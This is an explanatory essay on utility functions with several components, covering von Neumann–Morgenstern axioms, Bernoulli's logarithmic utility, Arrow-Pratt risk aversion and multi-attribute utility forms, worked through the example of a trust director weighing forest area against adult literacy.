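# Utility functions with several components: when one number is enough, and what logarithms imply about risk

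## Utility, lotteries and what risk aversion measures

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with larger numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The simplest textbook cases involve only one kind of good, usually money, but many agents care about several. A utility function for such an agent has to combine the amounts into one number, for example by adding them, multiplying them, or taking logarithms first. The choice of method matters most under uncertainty, because two functions can rank all certain outcomes the same way and still rank gambles differently.

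In our example, the director of a charitable trust cares about the area of forest that the trust protects and the number of adults it teaches to read, and neither is a means to the other. Forest and literacy are the two components of what she cares about. The variable x is the area of forest in square kilometres and y is the number of adults in hundreds, so (3, 4) means 3 square kilometres protected and 400 adults taught. Both are physical quantities that can be measured without judging how good they are.

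### Ranking utility and VNM utility

Suppose first that nothing is uncertain and that literacy is fixed. The director prefers more forest to less, so any function that gives larger areas larger numbers describes her preferences, including x, √x, x² and ln x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls such a function ordinal; ranking utility is a plainer name. Because any change of scale that keeps the order is allowed, averages of ranking utilities mean nothing. In the encyclopedia's example, one pair of prospects has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the order of the prospects, but the second pair then averages 5, which is more than the first pair's 3.

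Gambles need a tighter scale. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, for instance 1 square kilometre with probability ½ and 9 with probability ½. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

A von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility is a function on outcomes whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent ranks them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent has such a function exactly when her preferences satisfy a few axioms.

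The procedure for finding the numbers also explains what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. Give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, and ask what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would make a lottery ticket exactly as good as Bangkok for sure. If the answer is ¾, then Bangkok's utility is ¾. On a scale from 1 to 5 Bangkok would get 4, which lies three quarters of the way up. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and this is the only sort of freedom left: u may become au + b, with a positive. The zero and the unit are open to choice, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and everything else is fixed. (Economists have disputed whether the scale measures anything beyond choices among lotteries. William Baumol wrote in 1958, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that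 in the neoclassical economist's sense it is "just an ordinal measure".)

So x and ln x are interchangeable as ranking utilities, but as VNM utilities they can imply different choices. For example, the director might have to choose between 4 square kilometres for sure and the coin flip between 1 and 9. If her VNM utility is x, the flip has expected utility 5 and the sure option has 4, so she takes the flip. If it is ln x, the flip has expected utility 1.10 and the sure option has 1.39, so she takes the sure 4.

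### Bernoulli's logarithm and the certainty equivalent

Logarithmic utility came two centuries before the axioms. Mathematicians at the time valued a gamble at its expected payoff. Daniel Bernoulli objected to this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954). He described a very poor man with a ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, at even odds. The expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price.

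Bernoulli's remedy was to average utilities instead of ducats. He assumed that a small gain dx adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to existing wealth x: du = b·dx/x. Adding up the small gains from a starting wealth a gives u(x) = b ln(x/a). The constants a and b only set the zero and the unit of utility, so we can use ln x. By x Bernoulli meant everything a person has, including the capacity to earn, even if only by begging. On that definition, anyone who isn't starving has positive wealth, so ln x is defined for them. Likewise, for the director, x is all the forest under protection, not just the latest addition.

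The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. For the coin flip between 1 and 9 and an agent with VNM utility ln x, call this amount C. Then

ln C = ½ ln 1 + ½ ln 9 = ln 3,

so C is 3 square kilometres, while the mean of the flip is 5. EconPort's *An Introduction to Risk-Aversion* defines the risk premium as the gap between the mean and the certainty equivalent, here 2 square kilometres. She would give up that much expected forest to be rid of the uncertainty. Bernoulli's general rule is the same calculation: with equally likely totals, multiply them together and take the root whose degree is the number of cases, which is their geometric mean. His own example has two players with 100 ducats each, who stake 50 at even odds. Each then faces either 50 or 150, worth √(50 × 150), a little under 87 ducats, so a perfectly fair game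 costs each of them more than 13. A player who starts with 200 ducats and makes the same bet loses only about 6.

The puzzle behind the paper was a game that pays 1 ducat if a coin lands heads on the first throw, 2 if it first lands heads on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Its expected payoff is infinite, yet any reasonable person would gladly sell the chance to play for 20 ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten and about six to someone who owns a thousand. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had proposed a similar solution in 1728. One version used the square root of the payoff as utility, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats. Applied to the forest flip, Cramer's square root gives a certainty equivalent of 4, because √1 and √9 average 2, and 2 squared is 4.

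Bernoulli argued from how much a gain matters to which gambles a person should accept. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences among gambles and derived a utility from them. Either approach can yield the formula ln x. In Bernoulli's approach, it is a claim about how good each successive square kilometre is, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's it summarises which lotteries the director would choose.

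### Concavity and the Arrow-Pratt coefficient

Both √x and ln x flatten as x grows. The second square kilometre adds 0.69 to ln x, while the ninth adds 0.12. Such curves are concave, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never rises above it.

HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines an agent as risk averse if the certainty equivalent of every lottery is at most the mean, risk neutral if the two are always equal, and risk loving if the certainty equivalent is always at least the mean. For an agent who prefers more to less, it links risk aversion in this sense to a concave VNM utility, and risk neutrality to a straight line. Concavity implies risk aversion because it makes the utility of the mean at least as large as the expected utility, which is by definition the utility of the certainty equivalent. Since utility rises with the amount, the mean must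 be at least as large as the certainty equivalent. In the forest flip, the utility of the mean is ln 5, or 1.61, and the expected utility is ln 3, or 1.10.

To measure how averse an agent is, the obvious candidate is the second derivative u″, which measures how sharply the curve bends. It fails because a change from u to 4u + 1, which alters nothing about the agent, makes it four times as large. Dividing by the slope u′ cancels the factor, and the result is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, after the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statistician John Pratt:

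r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), which for ln x is (1/x²)/(1/x) = 1/x.

With twice as much forest, the ln x director is half as averse to a small gamble of a given size. HET Website derives an approximation for small risks, in which the risk premium is half of r(x) times the variance of the gamble. For Bernoulli's players, a stake of 50 ducats at even odds has variance 2,500, so the approximation gives a premium of 12.5 ducats at a wealth of 100 and 6.25 at a wealth of 200, close to the exact figures of 13.4 and 6.35. The approximation is less accurate for the forest flip, which is too large a risk, and gives a premium of 1.6 instead of the true 2.

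The dependence on x also explains why one merchant insures and another does not. In Bernoulli's example, a cargo is worth 10,000 rubles, five ships in a hundred sink, and insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the expected loss of 500. A merchant with logarithmic utility should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles and otherwise carry the risk himself. For ln x, the relative coefficient, x times r(x), equals 1 everywhere. Multiplying all of a gamble's outcomes by the same factor therefore leaves its certainty equivalent the same percentage below its mean. The flip between 10 and 90 square kilometres has a certainty equivalent of 30, which is 40% below its mean of 50.

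### Aversion to risk in a particular quantity

All these definitions compare a sure amount with a mean amount, so they apply only to things that can be measured in amounts. Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964) is about utility functions for money, and Zeckhauser and Keeler's *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (1970) restates his coefficient for wealth. For the director, the amount is an area of forest. Measuring the same forest in another way can change the label for her attitude to risk, even though her choices stay the same.

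Suppose the forests are square plots and someone records the side of each in kilometres. The flip between areas of 1 and 9 is then a flip between sides of 1 and 3, with a mean side of 2. The table gives the certainty equivalent for three possible VNM utilities, first as an area and then as the side of a plot with that area.

| VNM utility | Certainty equivalent as an area (mean 5) | Side of that plot (mean 2) |
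|---|---|---|
| x | 5: risk neutral | 2.24: risk loving |
| √x | 4: risk averse | 2: risk neutral |
| ln x | 3: risk averse | 1.73: risk averse |

The labels hold for other lotteries too, because as functions of the side s the three utilities are s², s and 2 ln s, which are convex, linear and concave respectively. A director with VNM utility √x is averse to risk in area but neutral about risk in side length, so calling her risk averse is incomplete without naming the quantity. Similarly, a director with utility ln x is risk neutral about the logarithm of the area.

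The word "aversion" can also mislead. The lecture chapter *Risk* considers a lottery with an 80% chance of nothing and a 20% chance of £1,000. An agent might prefer a sure £100, even though the lottery's expected payoff is £200. Utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for £0, £100 and £1,000 account for this preference, because they give the lottery an expected utility of 0.8, which is less than the sure sum's utility of 1. But the chapter objects that the falling worth of an extra pound has nothing to do with risk as such. Someone could find each extra pound less useful and still love the thrill of gambling, while someone who values every pound equally could still avoid risks. Some theorists answer that a VNM utility is only a record of choices among gambles. On either view, the Arrow-Pratt coefficient describes a pattern of choice over amounts of something, whatever explains that pattern.

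### Quantity, component utility and composite

Once literacy varies along with forest, "the forest number" can mean either the quantity of forest or its component utility. The quantity is an area, so x = 9 means nine square kilometres. A component utility is a VNM utility for lotteries over one component while the others stay fixed, and for forest it might be ln x. The composite is a single function of forest x and literacy y that someone proposes as the director's VNM utility, such as x + y, xy or ln x + ln y.

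When literacy is fixed at 400 adults, so that y = 4, each composite gives a component utility for forest. The composite ln x + ln y becomes ln x + 1.39, and since the constant only moves the zero, the component utility is ln x. The composite x + y becomes x + 4 and the product xy becomes 4x, so in both cases the component utility is x. The quantity and its component utility then have the same numerical values, which makes it easy to forget that one is an area and the other a scale for ranking lotteries. A reader who forgets this may mistake x and y in ln x + ln y for utilities, and conclude that the logarithms make the director risk averse over the utilities of her two causes.

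Judging that conclusion requires answering three questions. The first is whether a single number can represent an agent with independent concerns, or whether she needs a separate score for each. The second is how logarithms affect her choices, both between sure pairs such as (1, 9) and (5, 5) and between lotteries over such pairs. The third is which quantity those choices show the director to be risk-averse in, and whether risk aversion in the utilities themselves means anything.

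## Checking whether one number can represent the agent

One number can represent a director who cares about forest and literacy independently, if her preferences among lotteries are orderly enough. This is true however many things she cares about.

### The theorem for lists of amounts

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, give a compact version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent has a VNM utility exactly when her preferences among these lotteries meet four conditions:

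- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that the rest of the probability leads to the same thing in both cases.

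The only thing these conditions assume about an outcome is that a lottery can yield it. An outcome can be a sum of money, a city or a pair such as (3, 4), and the proof is the same in each case. The theorem therefore holds whether outcomes have one component, two or twenty.

The scores come from the same question the traveller answered about Bangkok. If both amounts run from 1 to 9, the worst outcome, (1, 1), scores 0 and the best, (9, 9), scores 1. The score of any other outcome is the probability p that makes the director indifferent between that outcome and a ticket that yields (9, 9) with probability p and (1, 1) otherwise. Such a p exists by continuity.

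If a director's composite is ln x + ln y, then (1, 1) is worth 0, (9, 9) is worth ln 9 + ln 9 = 4.39, and (3, 3) is worth ln 3 + ln 3 = 2.20. The ticket has expected utility 4.39p, which equals 2.20 when p is ½, so (3, 3) scores ½. It would score ¼ for a director whose composite is x + y, and 1/10 for one whose composite is xy. The theorem guarantees that such a p exists, but the director has to provide its value.

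The same scores rank lotteries. Suppose a project leads to (3, 3) or (9, 9) at even odds. Because (3, 3) is as good as its ticket, independence lets us replace it with the ticket. The project then yields either (9, 9) or (1, 1), and its chance of (9, 9) is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, which is also its expected score. This assumes that she treats a lottery over lotteries as one lottery with the same overall probabilities. Every lottery reduces to a ticket in this way, and she prefers the ticket with the better chance of (9, 9). A certain (5, 5) scores 0.73, so she would narrowly choose the project over it.

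The choice of end points doesn't limit which outcomes we can score. For an outcome better than (9, 9), such as (27, 27), we find the chance of getting it, with (1, 1) otherwise, that the director considers as good as getting (9, 9) for certain. For the sum-of-logs director this chance is ⅔, so (27, 27) scores 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1½ on the original scale.

### What the score leaves out

The outcomes (1, 9) and (9, 1) also score ½, because ln 1 + ln 9 is again 2.20. Nobody can tell from a score of ½ whether the trust protects one square kilometre or nine. Anyone who needs the amounts has to record them separately.

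Having a single score also doesn't mean that the director values only the one thing it measures. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, distinguish value monists, who believe that there is exactly one way of being good, from value pluralists, who believe that there are several. They call these ways dimensions of value, which they define as genuine and distinct respects in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value responds. One of their examples ranks things by a single number, the sum of the square roots of their scores on two dimensions, even though the dimensions remain distinct. Something that scores 49 on both gets 7 + 7 = 14, and something that scores 100 and 0 gets 10, so the first is better overall.

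Nor do two quantities in a utility function imply two values. Hedden and Muñoz describe a monist who values only total pleasure and might write her utility as the intensity of each pleasure times its duration. The function has two arguments, but a short intense pleasure and a long dull one are good in the same way, and she can swap one for the other without losing anything. So the form of a utility function does not settle how many values the agent has. A better sign of several values, which Hedden and Muñoz mention in a note, is regret over a choice that was no worse than the alternative. A director who picks (9, 1) over the equally good (1, 9) may well regret giving up 800 literate adults.

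Some pluralists think that values combine less regularly than any such formula allows. Hedden and Muñoz defend a principle they call Strong Pareto: if one thing is better than another on some dimension and at least as good on all the others, it is better overall. The philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees, arguing that more pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if the imbalance really makes the second life worse, then balance is a dimension too, and the second life scores badly on it. Similar reasoning applies to the director. The theorem would permit a composite that falls as forest grows, but if she thinks that more forest can make matters worse while literacy stays the same, she may care about a third thing that is missing from the list.

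Writing the composite as a function of x and y alone also assumes that nothing else affects how good an outcome is. Hedden and Muñoz defend a similar assumption about dimensions of value, which they call Dimensionalism, but only as a working hypothesis. They consider whether simplicity might matter more, relative to fit with the data, for a theory in physics than for one in ecology, and respond by looking for deeper dimensions that would explain the difference. Similarly, if the director would trade forest for literacy at different rates in dry and wet regions, forest area is probably too crude a measure of what she cares about.

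### Testing for transitivity

Asking the director to choose between each pair from a set of three outcomes tests whether her preferences are transitive. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no function can represent her preferences, because even a ranking utility would have to give A both a higher and a lower number than C.

With several components, a reasonable-looking rule can produce such a cycle. Suppose the trust also runs clinics, and the director prefers whichever option does better on more of the three components. Let the amounts of forest, literacy and clinics, in that order, be (1, 3, 2) for option A, (3, 2, 1) for B and (2, 1, 3) for C. Then A beats B on literacy and clinics, B beats C on forest and literacy, and C beats A on forest and clinics.

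The traditional objection to cyclic preferences is that they turn the agent into a money pump. Starting with C, the director pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so she has C again but is three pence poorer. The lecture chapter *Risk* points out that this works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A director who knows all the offers in advance can foresee that accepting A will lead her to C, and since she prefers B to C, she buys B and stops.

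The chapter therefore describes a different sequence, in which even an agent with foresight loses money. The director now owns A and can pay a penny to end the matter there. If she doesn't pay, she gets an offer of B, and if she turns that down, she chooses between A and C. She knows she would take C at the last step, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B at the step before. That leaves her choosing at the start between B and A less a penny. She prefers A less a penny, so she pays, though she could have kept A without paying by turning down every offer.

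### Completeness and the small-improvement test

Suppose the director compares (9, 1) with (1, 9) and says that neither is better. She may find them equally good, or she may be unable to compare them. We can find out which by improving one slightly and asking again. If she found them equally good, she must prefer (9.1, 1) to (1, 9), because she prefers it to (9, 1). If she still says that neither is better, she did not find the original two equally good, so completeness fails.

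Chang's version of this argument, as summarized in the blog post *Parity of Value* (2007), compares Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom is better than the other in creative genius. A slightly improved Mozart would be better than Mozart but still not better than Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo can't have been equals. Chang (2002) argued in *The possibility of parity* that two items can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par.

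Chang argues that items on a par are comparable. She starts with Talentlessi, a composer so bad that he is plainly worse than Michelangelo, and therefore comparable with him. Small improvements then turn him step by step into Mozart's equal, and she argues that no small step could make a comparable pair incomparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is a vague predicate and that the argument exploits this vagueness, much as someone might argue that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. This dispute matters little to anyone writing down a utility function. Whether the director's two outcomes are on a par or incomparable, she neither ranks them nor finds them equal, but any two numbers would either rank them or make them equal. Giving each outcome a range of numbers may not help either, since Chang argues in *Parity, interval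 value, and choice* that intervals of value can't model parity.

Doubts about completeness go back to the early years of the theory. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves, who called it "very dubious" whether the idealisation was appropriate. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that does without it. He considered all the axioms inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but thought that completeness was hard to accept even as an ideal. (One of his theorems was false as it stood. In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds under stronger assumptions.)

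A set of utility functions, rather than a single one, can represent an agent with incomplete preferences. She finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that such a set exists if her preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and meet a strong continuity condition. A weaker form of continuity is enough with finitely many outcomes, but McCarthy and colleagues showed that it is not always enough with infinitely many.

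For example, suppose the director is sure that her composite has the form w ln x + (1 − w) ln y, but knows only that the weight w is between 0.4 and 0.6. She can't rank (9, 1) against (1, 9), because (9, 1) is worth 0.88 and (1, 9) is worth 1.32 when w is 0.4, and the values are swapped when w is 0.6. Raising the forest in the first option from 9 to 10 square kilometres doesn't settle the ranking, because (x, 1) is at least as good as (1, 9) under every weight only when x reaches 27. But she can rank (4, 4) above both (9, 1) and (1, 9), because it is worth 1.39 under every weight.

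A single weight of ½ would be consistent with every strict preference this director has, but it would also rank (9, 1) and (1, 9) as equally good, which she does not believe. Someone who writes down ln x + ln y for her has decided for her how to compare the pairs she left open, and ought to ask her first.

Hedden and Muñoz, who take the argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare, show that dealing with gaps by ignoring any component on which two options are incomparable, and deciding on the rest, leads to a cycle. In their example, three people's lives matter, and a professor's life is incomparable with a journalist's, even if one of the two lives becomes slightly better.

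| Option | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | journalist | professor | slightly better professor |
| B | slightly better professor | journalist | professor |
| C | professor | slightly better professor | journalist |

A and B are comparable only for the third person, who does better under A, so A beats B. In the same way, B beats C because of the first person, and C beats A because of the second. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that an incomparable component must be allowed to count against a verdict, even though it favours neither side.

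In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that high-stakes AI systems should not maximise a single utility function, because some objectives can't be reduced to one another and, in population ethics, no complete ranking satisfies several strong intuitions at once. He proposes leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assigning probabilities to different rankings. The argument is strong when someone's principles conflict in this way, but having two objectives does not by itself mean that the director's principles do. If she can say how much forest would make up for any loss of literacy, and her answers are consistent, her ranking of sure outcomes is complete.

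### Continuity and absolute priority

Giving one component absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose the director says that literacy always comes first. Then no amount of forest would make up for one fewer literate adult, and forest matters only when two options tie on literacy. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same.

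We can ask her whether she would accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing one literate adult in return for eight more square kilometres of forest. If she refuses, we can ask about one in a billion. If she would refuse at every probability above zero, one number cannot represent her preferences. She prefers (9, 4) to (1, 4) and (1, 4) to (9, 3.99), where 3.99 means 399 literate adults instead of 400. Continuity requires some mixture of (9, 4) and (9, 3.99) to be exactly as good as (1, 4). But any chance of (9, 3.99) lowers expected literacy and makes the mixture worse than (1, 4). Without that chance, the mixture is just (9, 4), which is better than (1, 4).

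Strict priority can also make it impossible to represent an agent with one number when nothing is uncertain. Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that an agent has a continuous ranking utility over lists of amounts if her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity here concerns amounts, not probabilities. If she prefers one outcome to another, she still does after any small enough change in the amounts in either. Lexicographic preferences violate this condition, and a director who puts forest first has no ranking utility, not even a discontinuous one. For each area x, the number for (x, 2) would have to be higher than the number for (x, 1), which leaves a gap between them, and every gap contains a fraction. The gaps for different areas can't overlap, because the director always prefers a larger area. Each area would therefore need its own fraction, but there are more possible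 areas than fractions.

A director who puts literacy first has a ranking utility, because adults are counted in whole numbers. One such utility is n + x/(1 + x), where n is the number of adults and x is the area of forest in square kilometres. It works because the forest term is always less than 1. But it fails as a VNM utility. A guaranteed 400 adults and 1 square kilometre has a utility of 400.5. A gamble that always gives 9 square kilometres, but has a 1% chance of leaving 399 adults instead of 400, has an expected utility of 400.89. The formula therefore ranks the gamble higher, but the director would refuse it.

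If we drop continuity and keep the other conditions, each lottery gets a list of expected utilities instead of a single number. The agent compares the first entries, and compares the second only if the first are equal. For the literacy-first director, the list could be expected literacy followed by expected forest. Nakamura, of the University of Tsukuba, credits Melvin Hausner with the first theory of this kind, in 1954. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* contains a simpler derivation.

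The length of the list need not match the number of components. The sum-of-logs director has two components but needs only one number. Blume and colleagues give an example, due to John Chipman, of an agent who cares only about wealth but needs two. Her first utility is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 for anything else, and her second rises with wealth. She minimises the chance of bankruptcy, and considers expected wealth only when choosing between options where that chance is the same. Blume and colleagues also prove that with n outcomes the list never needs more than n − 1 entries.

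That director needs only one number because both her amounts stay above zero. Since ln 0 is minus infinity, extending her composite to an outcome with no forest would make her refuse any chance of that outcome, however small, no matter what she could gain. This would violate continuity. The formula would also assign minus infinity to every outcome with no forest, so it could not distinguish no forest with 100 literate adults from no forest with 900.

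Blume and colleagues report that critics of continuity suspect theorists assume it more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. But people who profess absolute priorities seldom follow them. If the trust hires a cheaper, slightly less reliable bus company to take teachers to their classes and spends the savings on forest, it accepts a slightly higher risk of a missed lesson in exchange for more forest. A large weight may describe such a director's preferences better than a strict priority. Suppose the forest can never exceed 100 square kilometres and her composite is x + 1,000,000n. One more adult then outweighs any possible gain in forest, but she will risk losing one adult to gain 100 square kilometres if the chance of that loss is below one in ten thousand.

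### Independence and the description of outcomes

In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) drop the other conditions in various combinations and find that some form of expected utility representation still exists as long as independence holds. You can test independence by asking the director to choose between A and B, then telling her that a coin toss will decide whether she gets her choice or some third outcome C, and asking whether she wants to change her choice. If she does, independence fails.

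The best-known failure comes from a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the version in *Risk*, an urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. In the first choice, one option pays £1,000 if the ball is green or blue, and the other pays £1,200 only if it is green. Neither pays anything for red. The second choice is the same except that red pays £1,000 under both options. Many people choose the possible £1,200 in the first choice and the certain £1,000 in the second. But the payment for red is the same for both options within each choice, so changing it should not affect which option they prefer.

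Another case in the chapter, from the economist Mark Machina, has two components. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child directly. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes, so it can't exceed both, as her preference would require. An agent can also violate independence by averaging each component separately over the chances and then combining the averages, but the mother does so because she values fairness, which is not irrational. The example resembles a standard objection to John Harsanyi's theorem, which uses the same axioms to combine the utilities of different people.

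The usual reply is that the outcomes were badly described. "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him", and once they have different utilities, the mother's preferences fit the theory. For Allais's choices, the description could include the frustration of drawing the blue ball after passing up a guaranteed £1,000. The chapter points out that this won't always work, because someone might have the same preferences about money that will go to her children after her death, when she can't feel frustrated. She may still care about having taken a risk when a safe option was available, and that can go into the description too.

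But if the director can always introduce new descriptions, no answer could count as a failure of independence. She therefore has to say what matters to her before she answers. If she cares whether villages get a fair chance at a new school, she has to list fairness from the start, alongside forest and literacy, and the composite needs a third argument.

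## Choosing how the components combine

The director could find her composite one point at a time by naming a ticket as good as each pair of amounts. With nine levels of forest and nine of literacy there are 81 pairs, and a third component with nine levels would make 729 combinations. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a shorter procedure, known as multi-attribute utility theory, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst first checks whether the director's attitude to one component depends on the levels of the others. If it doesn't, she can set a utility for each component separately and combine them with a few constants.

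### Three independence conditions

Preferential independence concerns outcomes that are certain. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) defines a group of components as preferentially independent when the agent's ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group is the same at every level of the other components. One can test this for forest by asking the director whether she prefers 5 square kilometres to 3 when 100 adults can read, and again when 900 can. Her preference will be the same unless more forest is sometimes worse, so the condition is easy to meet with two components.

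With three components, the test also applies to pairs. If we include the trust's clinics again, we can ask the director whether she would give up 1 square kilometre of forest so that 100 more adults can read, and whether her answer depends on the number of clinics. The lecture chapter *Separability* describes a tenant who fails a test like this. At £500 a month, the tenant prefers a flat of 50 square metres in the centre to one of 40 by the beach, but at £400 the tenant prefers the one by the beach. The tenant could still prefer larger flats to smaller ones at every rent and in every location.

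Utility independence is the corresponding condition for lotteries. Forest is utility independent of literacy if the director's preferences among forest lotteries do not depend on the level of literacy. An analyst can test this by asking for her certainty equivalent for the coin flip between 1 and 9 square kilometres when 100 adults can read, and again when 900 can. If her answer changes, the condition fails.

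We have to ask the same about literacy lotteries, because utility independence can hold in one direction only. Suppose her composite were y + x√y, where x is square kilometres of forest and y is literacy in hundreds of adults. She would value the forest flip at 5 square kilometres whatever the level of literacy, because the composite is linear in x. But she would value a flip between 100 and 900 adults at 481 adults if there were 1 square kilometre of forest, and at 431 if there were 9.

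Additive independence is stronger still, requiring that preferences among lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each component's amounts, and not on which amounts occur together. The test is a choice between two coin flips, one giving (9, 9) or (1, 1) and the other giving (9, 1) or (1, 9). In both flips, forest and literacy each have an even chance of being 1 or 9, so additive independence fails if the director prefers one flip to the other.

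The table applies the tests to three composites. The last, ln(x + y), makes a square kilometre of forest interchangeable with a hundred literate adults.

| Composite | Worth of the forest flip when y = 1 | Worth of the forest flip when y = 9 | Preferred coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln y | 3 | 3 | neither |
| xy | 5 | 5 | (9, 9) or (1, 1) |
| ln(x + y) | 3.47 | 4.42 | (9, 1) or (1, 9) |

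All three functions satisfy preferential independence. The composite ln(x + y) fails utility independence because the agent becomes less averse to risks involving forest as literacy rises. The product satisfies utility independence in both directions but fails additive independence. The sum of logs satisfies all three conditions.

### Additive for sure outcomes only

The product and the sum of logs rank all sure outcomes in the same order, because ln x + ln y is the logarithm of xy and logarithms preserve order. So we couldn't tell which of the two was the director's composite by asking her only about sure trade-offs. But they differ on risk. The product gives the flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1) an expected utility of 41 and the other flip only 9, while the sum of logs gives both 2.20.

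This matters because it is easy to read too much into a well-known theorem about when a ranking of sure outcomes is additive. As *Separability* explains, Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences over three or more components have an additive representation exactly when they satisfy preferential independence for every group of components. (Infinite sets of outcomes also require a technical condition.) With two components, a condition called double cancellation replaces preferential independence. Suppose A₁, A₂ and A₃ are three amounts of forest and B₁, B₂ and B₃ are three levels of literacy. If (A₁, B₁) is at least as good as (A₂, B₂), and (A₂, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₁), then (A₁, B₃) must be at least as good as (A₃, B₂). Additive scores always satisfy this, because when we add the two comparisons, the scores of A₂ and B₁ appear on both sides and cancel.

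A director with composite xy passes this test, and by the theorem a sum, ln x + ln y, ranks her sure outcomes. But that sum is not her VNM utility, so she needs a form that allows the two components to interact to rank lotteries.

### Deriving the form for two components

Suppose forest and literacy are each utility independent of the other. Let both run from 1 to 9, with component utilities u₁(x) and u₂(y), each scaled so that the worst amount gets 0 and the best gets 1.

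At any level of literacy y, the composite u(x, y) is a VNM utility for forest lotteries. By utility independence, it ranks those lotteries exactly as u₁ does, so the two can differ only in their zero and their unit:

u(x, y) = g(y) + h(y)·u₁(x), with h(y) positive.

The level of literacy can shift the zero, through g, and stretch the unit, through h, but it can't do anything else. Setting x to 1 makes u₁ equal 0, so g(y) is u(1, y). Setting x to 9 makes u₁ equal 1, so g(y) + h(y) is u(9, y). Substituting these gives

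u(x, y) = [1 − u₁(x)]·u(1, y) + u₁(x)·u(9, y).

We now need the composite only where forest is at its worst or its best. Because literacy is utility independent of forest, u₂ can describe both cases, again up to a zero and a unit:

u(1, y) = u(1, 1) + [u(1, 9) − u(1, 1)]·u₂(y)

u(9, y) = u(9, 1) + [u(9, 9) − u(9, 1)]·u₂(y)

Putting these into the previous equation and collecting terms gives the two-component form:

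**U = a + b·u₁ + c·u₂ + d·u₁u₂**

where

- a = u(1, 1)
- b = u(9, 1) − u(1, 1)
- c = u(1, 9) − u(1, 1)
- d = u(9, 9) − u(9, 1) − u(1, 9) + u(1, 1).

If (1, 1) scores 0 and (9, 9) scores 1, then a is 0, and b, c and d add up to 1. The constant b is the score for the best forest with the worst literacy, and c is the score for the reverse. The constant d is the remainder, 1 − b − c, which is positive if having both is worth more than the sum of having each alone, and negative if it is worth less.

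Additive independence forces d to be 0. A director who is indifferent between the two coin flips gives them the same expected utility, so

½u(9, 9) + ½u(1, 1) = ½u(9, 1) + ½u(1, 9).

Doubling both sides and moving everything to the left gives the definition of d on the left, so d = 0. In general we would have to repeat the coin-flip test for many pairs of levels, but once we have established utility independence in both directions, one test is enough. For the sum of logs on the scale from 0 to 1, b and c are ½ and d is 0. For the product, b and c are 0.1 and d is 0.8.

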